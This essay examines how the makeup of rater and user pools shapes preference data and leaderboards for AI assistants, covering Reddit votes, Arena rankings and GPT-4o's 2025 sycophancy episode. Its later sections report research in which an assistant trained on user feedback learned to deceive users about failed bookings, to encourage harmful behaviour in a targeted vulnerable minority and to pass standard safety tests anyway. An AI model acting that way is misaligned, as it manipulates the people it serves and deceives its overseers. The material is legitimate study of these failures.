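A developer could give weak judges less weight instead of excluding them. In *Identifying Expertise to Extract the Wisdom of Crowds*, Budescu and Chen studied 1,233 people who forecast almost 200 current events. They measured each person's contribution relative to the rest of the group and gave weight to people whose contribution was positive. This beat both an unweighted average and weights based on each person's own accuracy. The advantage over accuracy-based weights makes sense if votes correlate, because an accurate judge who always agrees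 with the others adds little. In the soccer data, however, two standard weighting methods brought only a slight gain.

### When nobody can tell who is good

These successes all relied on records of past performance, with a known result for each judgment. Other signs of skill, such as self-rated knowledge, can mislead. *Does the "surprisingly popular" method yield accurate crowdsourced predictions?* reports a forecasting experiment in which the 32 participants who described themselves as "extremely knowledgeable", about a tenth of the sample, made worse combined predictions than the whole sample.

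The researchers also gave everyone a 14-question knowledge test and planned to treat the top fifth as experts. But 116 people, more than a third of the sample, got every question right, so the test couldn't identify a top fifth. A majority vote among these high scorers was no more accurate than a majority vote of everyone. An objective test can therefore be useless for selecting raters if it is too easy or measures something that doesn't improve their judgments.

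Selecting raters also helps less when the average already works well. In *The motor Wisdom of the Crowd*, which tested physical skill rather than opinions, combining older children's attempts gave better results than combining younger children's on only two of five tasks. The researchers calculated that relying on one skilled person would beat the crowd only if that person could be reliably picked from the top 1.73% of performers.

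Some methods are designed to find the right answer without first identifying the experts. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (2017) argues that majority votes favor shallow, widely shared information over specialist knowledge. It proposes asking people for their own answer and a prediction of how others will answer, then choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. In the pool with 30% careful raters, 45% of all raters choose the accurate answer. If the raters had predicted that only 35% would choose it, this method would select it even though most raters did not.

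That works only if raters predict one another's choices in the right way, for instance because careful raters expect many others to fall for the joke. In the same forecasting experiment, the method's predictions mostly matched the majority's. It did worse than a simple majority among the self-described experts, although it did best among people with high test scores.

Preference data rarely include an outcome, like a match result, that could be used to check a rater's skill. Measuring skill by how often a rater agrees with the others would work in the pool with 60% careful raters, because careful raters agree with the majority more often. It would fail in a large pool with 30% careful raters, where the majority usually prefers the witty answer. Casual raters agree with that choice 70% of the time and careful raters only 20%, so a developer who removed the raters who disagreed most would mainly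 remove the careful ones.

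## What do different rater pools reward in assistants' answers?

Votes taken from a voting site keep all of that site's distortions, and preference labeling avoids only some of them.

| Condition | Found votes | Paid comparisons | Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters see other people's votes | Usually | Usually not | No |
| Early votes affect who sees an answer | Yes | No | No |
| Raters choose what to judge | Yes | Mostly not | Yes, by writing the prompt |
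| Raters can choose without reading closely | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Herding mostly disappears when raters work alone. Position bias can remain even when they compare only two answers, but developers can turn most of it into random error by shuffling the order of the answers.

Limited effort and knowledge are harder to remove. For *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), 468 workers from the recruitment site Prolific assessed 900 answers from AI assistants, with each answer assessed about five times. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, each worker's agreement with the average of the others was only 0.32. The AI model o3 agreed with the workers' average more closely, at 0.58. The researchers read the cases where o3 and the workers disagreed and tended to side with o3. They suspected that the workers had too little time or knowledge of the subject.

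Raters also disagree with themselves. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten raters judged the same pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons. We would expect that figure if each rater had a usual choice for each pair and made it 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The sample is tiny, but the result fits the warning from Ghafouri and colleagues that some recorded choices may not reflect any settled preference.

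### How Reddit scores become preference data

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset is a well-known example of found votes. Kawin Ethayarajh and colleagues built its 385,563 pairs of comments from 18 subreddits where people ask questions or give instructions and readers value helpful replies. r/AskEngineers supplied the most pairs, 62,888, and the two cooking forums, r/AskCulinary and r/AskBaking, together supplied a quarter. The other subreddits cover subjects such as law, medicine, philosophy and car repair. r/AskHistorians, which has unusually strict moderators, supplied less than 1%.

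Each pair consists of two direct replies to the same post. The builders could not simply prefer the one with the higher score, because earlier comments have more time to collect votes. They therefore kept a pair only if the later comment had the higher score. Suppose one reply appears at noon and ends with a score of 45, and another appears at one o'clock and ends with 120. The dataset records a preference for the second. If the reply that scored 120 had come first, the builders would have left the pair out, because its lead might be due to its head start. (One line of the dataset's documentation states this rule backwards, but the introduction and the definition of the field for the time gap agree on the version given here.)

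The builders also required a score of at least 10 for the post and at least 2 for each comment (comments start at 1). They excluded comments by moderators, deleted users and the person who asked the question. To find posts, they took the 1,000 highest-scoring posts in each subreddit and searched for 25 posts similar to each, so the data lean toward popular threads.

The timing rule removes the advantage of posting early, but a reply can still benefit from a lucky first vote or from being quick to read. The rule also discards every case in which the best reply came first and stayed ahead. Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that herding remains, so the recorded preferences may differ from what people would choose independently. They also caution that the preferred comment isn't necessarily more factual.

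Voters on different subreddits prefer different kinds of comments. A model trained on all 18 subreddits picked the preferred comment 72% to 73% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 65% to 80% on individual subreddits. Models trained on one subreddit did poorly on an unrelated one, such as when they were trained on cooking and tested on cars. All 18 subreddits had at least 100,000 subscribers, so the dataset can't show whether voters on small subreddits prefer different answers from those on large ones.

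### A method for finding what raters reward

*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to automatically find the features that lead raters to prefer an answer. Researchers who test only the features they already suspect matter, such as politeness, may miss others.

They first convert each answer into a list of 1,536 numbers that represents its meaning, and subtract one answer's list from the other's. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then learns to describe these differences using 32 features, of which only about four are active for any one pair. This stage doesn't use the raters' choices, so it finds differences between the answers whether or not anyone cares about them.

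Next, the language model GPT-5 reads five pairs in which a feature is strong and describes the feature in words, such as "uses emojis". A smaller model applies that description to 300 other pairs, and the researchers keep the feature only if the smaller model's judgments agree with the feature's values better than chance would explain.

Finally, they fit a formula much like Bradley and Terry's to the raters' choices:

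P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(-(a + b × feature + c × length difference)))

The length term separates the effect of a feature, such as a friendly tone, from the effect of a longer answer. The researchers report each result as a win-rate change. A change of +10 means that, with length held constant, an answer's predicted chance of winning is ten percentage points higher when it has more of the feature than its rival, rather than less.

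The features capture much of what raters reward, achieving on average about two-thirds of a trained reward model's improvement over guessing. Some raters had written down their reasons, which the method never used. In 60% of 5,000 cases, the reason matched at least one feature active for that pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features. But the formula finds correlations, so a feature may predict choices without causing them.

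### What the raters preferred

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets and focused on five. Their Reddit data came from a second version of the Stanford dataset. They kept only pairs in which the preferred comment had at least ten upvotes and twice as many as the other, and used no more than 1,000 pairs from any subreddit. The Arena data were votes from its public site. HH-RLHF is the published version of Bai and colleagues' comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness.

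The other two datasets record paid raters' opinions on questions about values. In PRISM, raters talked with language models, often about contested subjects such as abortion and religion, and ranked replies from several of the 21 models in the study. Community Alignment, described in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has 3,603 raters from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. They were told to follow their own opinions rather than an outside standard.

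| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Win-rate change (points) | Pairs with the feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice | +31 | 19% |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 | 18% |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 | 10% |
| Reddit | A joke or one-liner instead of guidance | +3 | 11% |
| Arena | Headings, lists and bold type | +19 | 45% |
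| Arena | Cautious, noncommittal wording | -21 | 22% |
| Arena | Refusal | -31 | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Uncertainty or deflection instead of a direct answer | -14 | 23% |
| HH-RLHF | Going along with a violent or illegal request | -14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 | 10% |
| PRISM | Declining to give an opinion on a controversial topic | -14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions | +36 | 24% |
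| Community Alignment | Prose instead of a list | -48 | 16% |

The Reddit results only weakly support the complaint that voters reward jokes. Jokes had an effect of just three points, which may be chance, since 15 of the 25 Reddit features had larger effects and only 12 predicted votes to a statistically significant degree. The comparison also holds length constant, so even if a joke like "Move the sofa" does slightly better than an equally short serious reply, it might not do better than three paragraphs on how to treat a wine stain. Direct advice helped most on Reddit.

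The result for anecdotes is also less clear than it looks. One feature, anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance, gained ten points, but another, general advice instead of personal anecdotes, gained seven. A short description can't fully capture a feature the network has learned, and Movva and colleagues recommend reading the underlying examples before drawing conclusions.

To compare the datasets directly, a language model labeled 10,000 pairs from each one for the same set of features. Flippant jokes in place of substantive advice raised an answer's predicted chance of winning on Reddit and Arena and lowered it in HH-RLHF. An informal tone with jokes, exclamations or emojis was a strong advantage on Arena, but in PRISM it was the biggest disadvantage of any feature compared. Reddit's voters liked answers that took a critical stance and emphasized harms, while Community Alignment's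 raters disliked them. Many developers mix these datasets and may be training their models on contradictory preferences.

Raters in all five generally liked direct answers that stayed on topic, and they preferred structured formatting to paragraphs of prose.

### Changing 1,000 labels

Movva and colleagues looked at the Arena pairs where the refusal feature was strongest. Typically, one model had refused a toxic request, correctly in their view, and the other had complied. Users overwhelmingly voted for the model that complied. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost 14 points, even when the researchers left out every pair containing an explicit refusal.

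The researchers then reversed the preference in up to 1,000 of these pairs, so that the refusal counted as the winner. They trained reward models on the original and altered data and tested them on RewardBench 2, a standard benchmark for reward models. On the safety problems, the model trained on the original votes chose the right answer 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. With 1,000 labels reversed, accuracy rose to 46.2%. Scores on the other subjects, including mathematics and following instructions, showed no clear change.

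A fairly small number of votes can therefore do a lot of harm to a reward model, and a developer who can find them can undo much of it. But even after those votes were reversed, the model got only 46.2% of the safety problems right. Someone who asked for an explicit story and voted for the model that wrote one also probably reported their preference accurately rather than making a careless mistake. Reversing that vote makes sense if raters are meant to stand in for a developer who wants refusals, but not if the aim is to learn what Arena's users like.

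### Why these differences aren't only about the raters

The study can't show that Reddit users are especially fond of jokes, that Arena users care little about safety or that paid raters are easily offended, because the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. People wrote the Reddit replies, while language models wrote the answers in the other four datasets. Arena users judged replies to their own requests, so those who asked for something toxic usually wanted it. Some of Bai and colleagues' workers were looking for the more harmful reply, not the better one. The same person might therefore vote against a refusal on Arena and for one in HH-RLHF.

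The preferences a dataset can reveal depend on the answers raters are shown. If both answers in every pair are secular, for example, the dataset can't reveal a preference between religious and secular advice. PRISM and Community Alignment gave raters the same instruction, to start conversations about their values, but showed them different kinds of answers. PRISM's answers came from 21 models and varied mostly in style, tone and whether the model engaged with the question at all. Community Alignment's came from a single model that researchers had prompted to write four replies with diverse values, so they varied more in what they recommended.

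The answers being compared can also give a misleading picture of what raters prefer. In Community Alignment, answers that emphasized environmental sustainability lost 34 points, even though 75% of the raters placed themselves in the political center or on the left. The examples suggest that raters were rejecting irrelevant lectures. When one person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing answer opened with a statement that sustainability should come first. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to score environmental advice low even when somebody asks for it.

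### The same answers judged by different people

To isolate the effect of a pool's makeup, researchers need different kinds of raters to judge the same answers. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) used MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs of answers. The main analysis covered the 2,885 pairs on which the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and the two experts did too. The crowdworkers and experts still gave different verdicts on 23.6% of these pairs, including cases where only one group called a tie, and they chose opposite winners on 9.2%.

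This is weaker evidence for a difference between the two pools than it seems, because two people can agree by chance. Suppose all four raters, expert or not, have the same 80% chance of choosing answer A. The chance that two of them both choose A is 0.64, and the chance that they both choose B is 0.04. Among pairs on which both groups are unanimous, the groups would name opposite winners this often:

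(2 × 0.64 × 0.04) / (0.64 + 0.04)² = 0.11

Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for the whole 9.2%. The experts disagreed with each other on 50.1% of all pairs. A fair test would compare the gap between experts and crowdworkers with the gap between two groups of crowdworkers, which would require more raters per pair.

The disagreements also largely canceled out when Jha used the votes to rank six language models. Experts and crowdworkers produced the same ranking, even though switching groups moved the models' win rates by up to 2.8 points. Jha calculates that shifts of this size would change the order of at least two models 28% of the time in a ranking of six, and 86% of the time in a ranking of ten. Reward models learn from individual comparisons, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the choice of raters doesn't affect their training data.

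Experts and crowdworkers differed far more when they rated summaries of news articles in SummEval, an older test dataset. According to *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), the two groups' ratings of the same summaries were almost uncorrelated. Experts' ratings distinguished between the systems that wrote the summaries, while crowdworkers' ratings depended mainly on which article was summarized, perhaps because they were rating the story more than the summary. An AI judge's scores had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers', so its measured agreement with humans depended almost entirely on which group the researchers used.

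*LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) likewise found that two AI judges agreed with the experts more than the crowd did on coherence, consistency and relevance. On fluency, neither the crowd nor the AI judges agreed with the experts. In Jha's data, by contrast, three AI judges agreed with the crowd about four to seven points more than with the experts. AI judges evidently have no general tendency to agree more with experts.

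Differences between social groups can also carry over into a trained model. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers from a common set of 1,761, all on gender-related topics. Men rated the answers as less toxic than women did. Conservative participants rated them as more emotionally aware than liberal participants did, and Black participants rated them higher on emotional awareness than white participants did.

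Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on ratings from one group at a time, using equal numbers of ratings so that the amount of data couldn't explain the results. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher for emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'. These effects are consistent but fairly small. Training on everyone's ratings lowered toxicity by 0.242, about seven times the difference between training on women's and men's ratings.

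How Ali and colleagues combined the ratings mattered more than whose ratings they used. Training on each answer's majority rating lowered toxicity by only 0.158, and keeping just the answers all raters agreed on lowered it by 0.039. The researchers conclude that disagreement contains useful information, although keeping every rating also gave the models more examples.

The demographic makeup of a rater pool doesn't always affect its preferences. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose the better action in everyday scenarios, with ten raters judging each scenario. All the recorded demographic groups chose actions showing a given trait at similar rates. Most of the raters lived in the United States or Britain, so a pool drawn from more countries might have given a different result.

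An average can also hide people with the opposite taste. On average, Community Alignment's raters disliked prose more than any other feature, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of them preferred it to lists. How strongly raters favored one over the other varied with age, education and gender, so the pool's average depends partly on who the developer recruits.

No published study appears to follow one pool of preference raters as it grows while keeping the questions, answers and instructions the same. The closest experiment varies the number of comparisons instead. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports that adding 12 million unchecked pairs to a small starting set barely improved a reward model, while adding carefully checked pairs improved it steadily. This result doesn't show whether a pool of 10,000 raters would reward different answers from a pool of 100.

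### Length, confidence and accuracy

Even experts tend to favor longer answers, whether for their length or for something that comes with it. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practicing lawyers to judge legal documents that a language model had written at three levels of quality. The lawyers preferred the higher-quality document in 66.9% of comparisons, but that document was usually also the longer one.

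To separate the two, the researchers regenerated the weaker document in some pairs to reverse which one was longer, and had returning lawyers judge 300 of these new pairs. They estimate that length was associated with about 66% of the amount by which the lawyers' preference for the better document exceeded the 50% expected from guessing. If the same share applies to the overall figure, length would account for about 11 of the 17 points above chance.

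This preference for length may reflect quality rather than bias. A good legal analysis needs space to cover unusual cases and competing interpretations, and the researchers had created the quality levels partly by asking for more depth and completeness. The estimate also assumes that being longer helps the better document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it. But a reward model trained on these lawyers' judgments could easily learn to favor length itself and give high scores to padding.

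Raters differ a good deal in how much they favor longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares human and AI judgments in several languages, raters favored longer answers most often in Hindi, where they chose the longer one as more relevant 85.6% of the time. In a test sample from *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), a dataset of preferences between long answers to questions, humans had chosen the shorter answer in 248 of the 419 cases where GPT-4o disagreed with them. Because this count covers only disagreements, it shows that the humans liked length less than GPT-4o did, but not that they preferred short answers.

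Movva and colleagues' results suggest that raters also reward confidence, although not on every subject. A definitive answer gained eight points on Reddit, while expressing uncertainty or deflecting lost 14 in HH-RLHF. The researchers warn that a model trained on HH-RLHF may learn not to admit uncertainty even when it should, citing Zhou and colleagues' earlier finding that training on this dataset makes models more overconfident. In PRISM, however, asserting a definitive opinion lost eight points. Its raters often discussed religion and politics, where they wanted the model to engage but stay balanced.

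None of these results directly measures how often raters choose a confident wrong answer over a hesitant right one. Movva and colleagues removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as math and coding problems, because correctness might have been the main reason for raters' choices and their method was unlikely to detect it. A preference for directness may therefore be reasonable in their data, where most questions asked for advice or opinions.

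Human raters may also reward sycophancy, or agreeing too readily with the user, less often than the AI judges that sometimes replace them. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) compared the choices of people and AI judges on answers that researchers had altered to add a particular flaw. The AI judges chose the sycophantic version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time.

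## What happens when open user votes steer an assistant?

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, after training it partly on users' votes. The new version agreed with people far too readily. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week at the time.

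### What changed in GPT-4o

The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI's staff could see that the model wasn't behaving as they intended. That night they changed its system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI published two explanations. In the first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, dated May 2, gives more detail about the training.

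OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (the company's written rules for model behavior), and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks in ChatGPT. It also included fresher data and changes to ChatGPT's memory of its users.

Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. The company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

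For example, suppose a candid answer scores 1.0 on the primary signal and 0.2 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on the primary signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.75 |

The flattering answer scores higher once the primary signal's weight falls below about 64%. The model's behavior can therefore change sharply even if the same people keep voting the same way for the same reasons.

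### Why the tests didn't stop the release

Before the launch, OpenAI ran an A/B test in which a small number of users tried the new version. In such tests, the company compares versions by users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between two replies, and how they use the product. The users in this test seemed to like the update. OpenAI's automated evaluations also looked good, but none of those required for a launch measured sycophancy.

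Some of the expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said this one felt slightly off. They didn't explicitly report sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI relied on favorable numbers from users rather than a vague warning from a few specialists, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test was a poor check on this change because one of its measures was the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to training. A model trained to earn thumbs-up clicks should do well on a test that counts them, and testing the update on more users would not have changed that.

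OpenAI is less certain about the cause than about what it changed, what its tests showed and when it withdrew the update. Neither account compares versions trained with and without the thumbs signal. In the second, OpenAI says only that the changes "may have played a part" and that user feedback "likely" amplified the problem. The company had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

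If OpenAI's explanation is right, the main problem was how it optimized the model. The size of the pool probably wasn't the cause, since even the small group in the A/B test liked the update. The pool's makeup is harder to rule out, because users chose whether to click a thumb, and OpenAI doesn't describe who did or how they differed from other users. They were also rating replies to their own messages, so they were the ones being flattered. The expert testers knew the company's rules well and were judging whether the model followed them rather than whether they enjoyed the conversation.

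OpenAI kept using user feedback, noting that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. It promised to block launches over problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to test for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let volunteers try some models early. In its first account, it said it would revise its use of feedback to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction, which would keep the same raters but ask them something closer to what the company wants to know.

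### A model that treats 2% of users differently

Researchers can't rerun the events of April 2025 with different users, but they can train a model on simulated users and decide what those users reward. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, mainly with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training.

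Other language models played the users and rated the conversations. The researchers trained the assistant on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, collected new conversations with the updated assistant, and repeated the cycle. They used four kinds of conversation, with about 128,000 starting points in all.

| Situation | What earned good ratings | What the assistant learned to do |
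|---|---|---|
| A user describes a temptation, such as drug use | Support for giving in to it | Encourage the user, sometimes with practical advice |
| A user wants a ticket, but the booking tool fails | No mention of the failure | Report a successful booking, or cast doubt on the trip |
| A user wonders whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | A pleasant experience after trying it | Leave out the drawbacks |
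| A user asks a political question | Agreement with the user's views | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The assistant behaved well in almost all of these situations at the start, apart from some cases of the third kind. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and then became more extreme.

These runs assumed that every user would reward the harmful reply. That is fairly plausible for the booking, because no user can see that the tool has failed. It is much less plausible for personal problems, where many people would appreciate an unwelcome truth. Williams and colleagues therefore divided the users in those conversations into a susceptible group, who rewarded encouragement, and a larger group, who rewarded sound advice. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the assistant learned to encourage harmful behavior in that group while giving everyone else appropriate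 advice.

The assistant could tell susceptible users from others by using background information about each user. The descriptions of susceptible users implied that they were gullible or relied too heavily on the chatbot, but the assistant also learned to target these users when the descriptions didn't mention gullibility.

This can happen even when most users want sound advice. Suppose a good rating counts as 1 and a bad one as -1, and 2% of users want encouragement while the rest want sound advice.

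| What the assistant does | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourages everyone | -0.96 |
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 |
| Encourages the susceptible 2% and advises the rest | 1.00 |

Because the assistant can adapt its replies to each person, it gets the highest average score by giving each group what that group rewards. The 98% of users who reward sound advice never see the replies that susceptible users get, so they can't vote those replies down. If the assistant had to treat everyone alike, the votes of the 98% would lead training to favor sound advice.

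This problem differs from the one in Condorcet's theorem, where everyone votes on the same question. Here the average user is an excellent judge, but the makeup of the pool still matters because the assistant can learn from each group of users separately. Recruiting more users in the same proportions would not help, because a service with ten million users would have 200,000 susceptible ones, giving the assistant plenty of examples from which to learn how to please them. Williams and colleagues saw little sign of the effect weakening even when fewer than 2% of users were susceptible.

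Paid comparisons offer some protection, since a model usually has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer. It can learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't learn to single out one annotator in fifty. The researchers note an exception when annotators hold the conversations themselves, as Bai and colleagues' crowdworkers did, because people reveal a lot about themselves in conversation.

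A developer could also miss the problem. In the table, targeting the susceptible users raises the average rating by only 0.04, which looks like a small improvement. Williams and colleagues ran some standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity on the model trained with 2% susceptible users, and its scores were the same as before training. OpenAI noticed the trouble with GPT-4o within three days, but a version that flattered only one user in fifty might have stayed in use longer.

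The researchers tried two remedies. First, they mixed existing safety data, including Bai and colleagues' comparisons, into the training. This did little to reduce the harmful behavior, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so the model looked safer than it was.

The researchers also had a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before training. This often helped, but none of the four versions they compared was clearly the best. In the booking conversations, the assistant switched from reporting false successes to discouraging users from booking, which is harder for a filter to recognize as dishonest. For instance, it raised doubts about the weather at their destination.

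These experiments show what optimization can do when a minority of users is susceptible, but they don't show how common such people are or whether they would reward a chatbot for encouraging them. The researchers wrote the users' preferences into the simulation, and they acknowledge that the setup for the third kind of conversation was unrealistic. Cost and ethical problems kept them from training on real people's feedback. They also found harmful behavior in larger models from Google's Gemma 2 family, so the result isn't limited to one small Llama model.

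The harm in this experiment depended on both the makeup of the user pool and the training. A susceptible minority of users rewarded bad advice, and training produced an assistant that gave it to them while keeping everyone else's approval. This would not have happened without those users. It also would not have happened if the assistant had been unable to tell users apart, because the majority would have outvoted the minority.

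### How Arena's votes become ratings

User votes can also steer an assistant without entering its training data. A developer can put several versions of a model to a public vote and release the one people prefer. The best-known place to do this is Arena (formerly LMArena), where visitors vote between two unnamed models.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley-Terry formula. This is fairer than counting each model's wins, because beating a strong opponent raises a rating more than beating a weak one. The published ratings resemble chess ratings. If model A leads model B by d points, the usual formula for such a scale is:

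P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^(-d/400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time. The leading models are now much closer. 凤凰网's *AI大模型周榜* (2026) summarizes the overall ranking for November 16-22, 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first with 1527 points, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 entered in seventh place with 1503, the same score as the company's earlier Claude Opus 4.6. With a 24-point gap, voters would choose Gemini over Claude only about 53.4% of the time. Seventh place led tenth by only two points, which corresponds to a win rate of 50.3%.

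The site's audience has grown quickly. It had a million monthly visitors when its founders turned it into a company in spring 2025, according to McKay's *Chatbot Arena Rebrands as LMArena, Becomes a Company*. In January 2026, Arena reported more than 5 million monthly users in 150 countries. By June, it had over 10 million monthly visitors and had collected more than 82 million votes, according to *$100M in eight months* by its chief executive, Angelopoulos. It had reached 3 million votes in April 2025. The later total includes votes on images and video, so it may overstate the growth in votes on text.

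Having this many votes helps tell similar models apart. If two models were compared only with each other, about 800 votes would usually be enough to distinguish a 24-point gap from a tie, but a two-point gap would take about 116,000. However, the extra votes only make it clearer which model the site's visitors prefer.

Those visitors have also changed. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. Russian alone rose from 1% to 15.7% by December 2024. Mathematics, coding and longer conversations also became more common. The researchers describe the audience as leaning toward software developers, and a sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* but none about Chaucer.

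A change in the questions users ask can alter the ranking even if every model stays the same. It can also make old scores misleading, because Arena retires models, and a retired model's rating reflects only the questions people asked before it was retired. Singh and colleagues simulated this with four models and two types of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first type and 20% on the second, and the simulated users gradually moved from the first type to the second. When the researchers retired D halfway through, the final order of the four models differed from the order when they kept it.

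That effect comes from a change in the mix of users and questions, so a site that grew without changing the mix would avoid it. The simulation shows that retiring models can distort a ranking, but the researchers chose win rates that made the models' strengths very different, so it doesn't measure how much retirement has distorted Arena's real ranking.

### Picking the version that voters like

Most of *The Leaderboard Illusion* is about what AI companies do with the votes. Singh and colleagues combined records of about 2 million comparisons and found that companies could test several unreleased versions of a model under anonymous labels, then publish a score for only one. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which submits models to Arena.

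Between January and March 2025, the researchers counted 10 such versions from Google and 27 from Meta, which released its Llama 4 models shortly afterward. These counts are approximate because the researchers identified the makers by asking the anonymous models who built them. They found none from universities and suspected that only some developers knew they could submit such versions. Arena replied that its policy had been public since March 2024, that any developer may submit as many versions as the site can handle, and that it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself.

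Testing many versions can raise a score by luck alone. With 3,000 votes, a rating typically misses a model's true value by about six points in either direction. If a company submitted 50 identical copies and kept the best score, that score would on average be about 14 points too high. Arena estimates a similar error of around 11 points for the same number of tests and votes, and notes that it disappears as new votes arrive after the release.

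Singh and colleagues reported much larger gains from simulations, but their paper gives about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the size of the gain depended on how widely the researchers had chosen to spread the simulated scores. This is a good reason not to use either number as an estimate of what happened on the site.

The researchers also tested this in practice by submitting two identical copies of a Cohere model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them. Arena pointed out that the margins of error overlapped, so the ratings were consistent with the copies being equal. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them, but those margins overlap as well. The experiment shows that luck can move a model several places in a crowded ranking,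 but it is weaker evidence that a company can gain much by choosing carefully between versions.

Versions of a model do differ, though, and new votes won't remove an advantage that comes from a real difference. Arena considers this a benefit because a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. It is a benefit if the version Arena's visitors prefer is also the best one for the people who will use it. But if a version wins by suiting those visitors' tastes, more votes from them will keep it ahead.

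Meta's Llama 4 Maverick is the clearest example. In early April 2025 it rose to second place on LMArena's leaderboard, which puzzled people who had tried the public release and thought it worse than models ranked below it. *Researchers Say the Most Popular Tool for Grading AIs Unfairly Favors Meta* explains that Meta may have entered a slightly different version, "optimized for conversationality". LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customized to appeal to human preferences (quoted in Willison, 2025). The site published more than 2,000 of the model's contests and added the public release to its tests.

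The voters in this case compared two replies and chose the one they liked, and their choices may have accurately reflected their tastes. The same crowd judged all the models, so its size and makeup don't explain why this one did so well. Meta had tuned one version for the contest and released another, so the ranking described a model that the public couldn't use.

Arena (2026) has since tightened its rules. Developers who want an early score must confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model from the ranking if the two differ. Scores from early tests remain preliminary until enough people have voted after the release.

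These rules deal with the Maverick problem and with lucky scores, but they don't stop a company from testing many versions and releasing the one that does best. Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish every score and to limit private tests, perhaps to three versions at a time. Arena still allows several versions and shares the results with the developer privately. Willison thought Arena's original reply had avoided this point, and that private testing gives companies an incentive to game the ranking while hiding how their other versions did. Some of the companies Arena ranks are also its customers. Its revenue reached $100 million a year in June 2026, which *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) attributes to its paid evaluation service.

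### Training on what Arena's users ask

A company can also train on the conversations its models have on the site. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google's models had received 19.2% of all the data and OpenAI's 20.4%. Arena disputed their figure of about 9% for open models and put the share at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding models whose makers publish the weights but not everything else brings the researchers' own total to 38.6%.

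To test how useful such data are, the researchers trained three copies of a Cohere model with different amounts of Arena data. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the site, with GPT-4o judging the answers against those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

| Share of training data from Arena | Wins on ArenaHard | Correct on MMLU |
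|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

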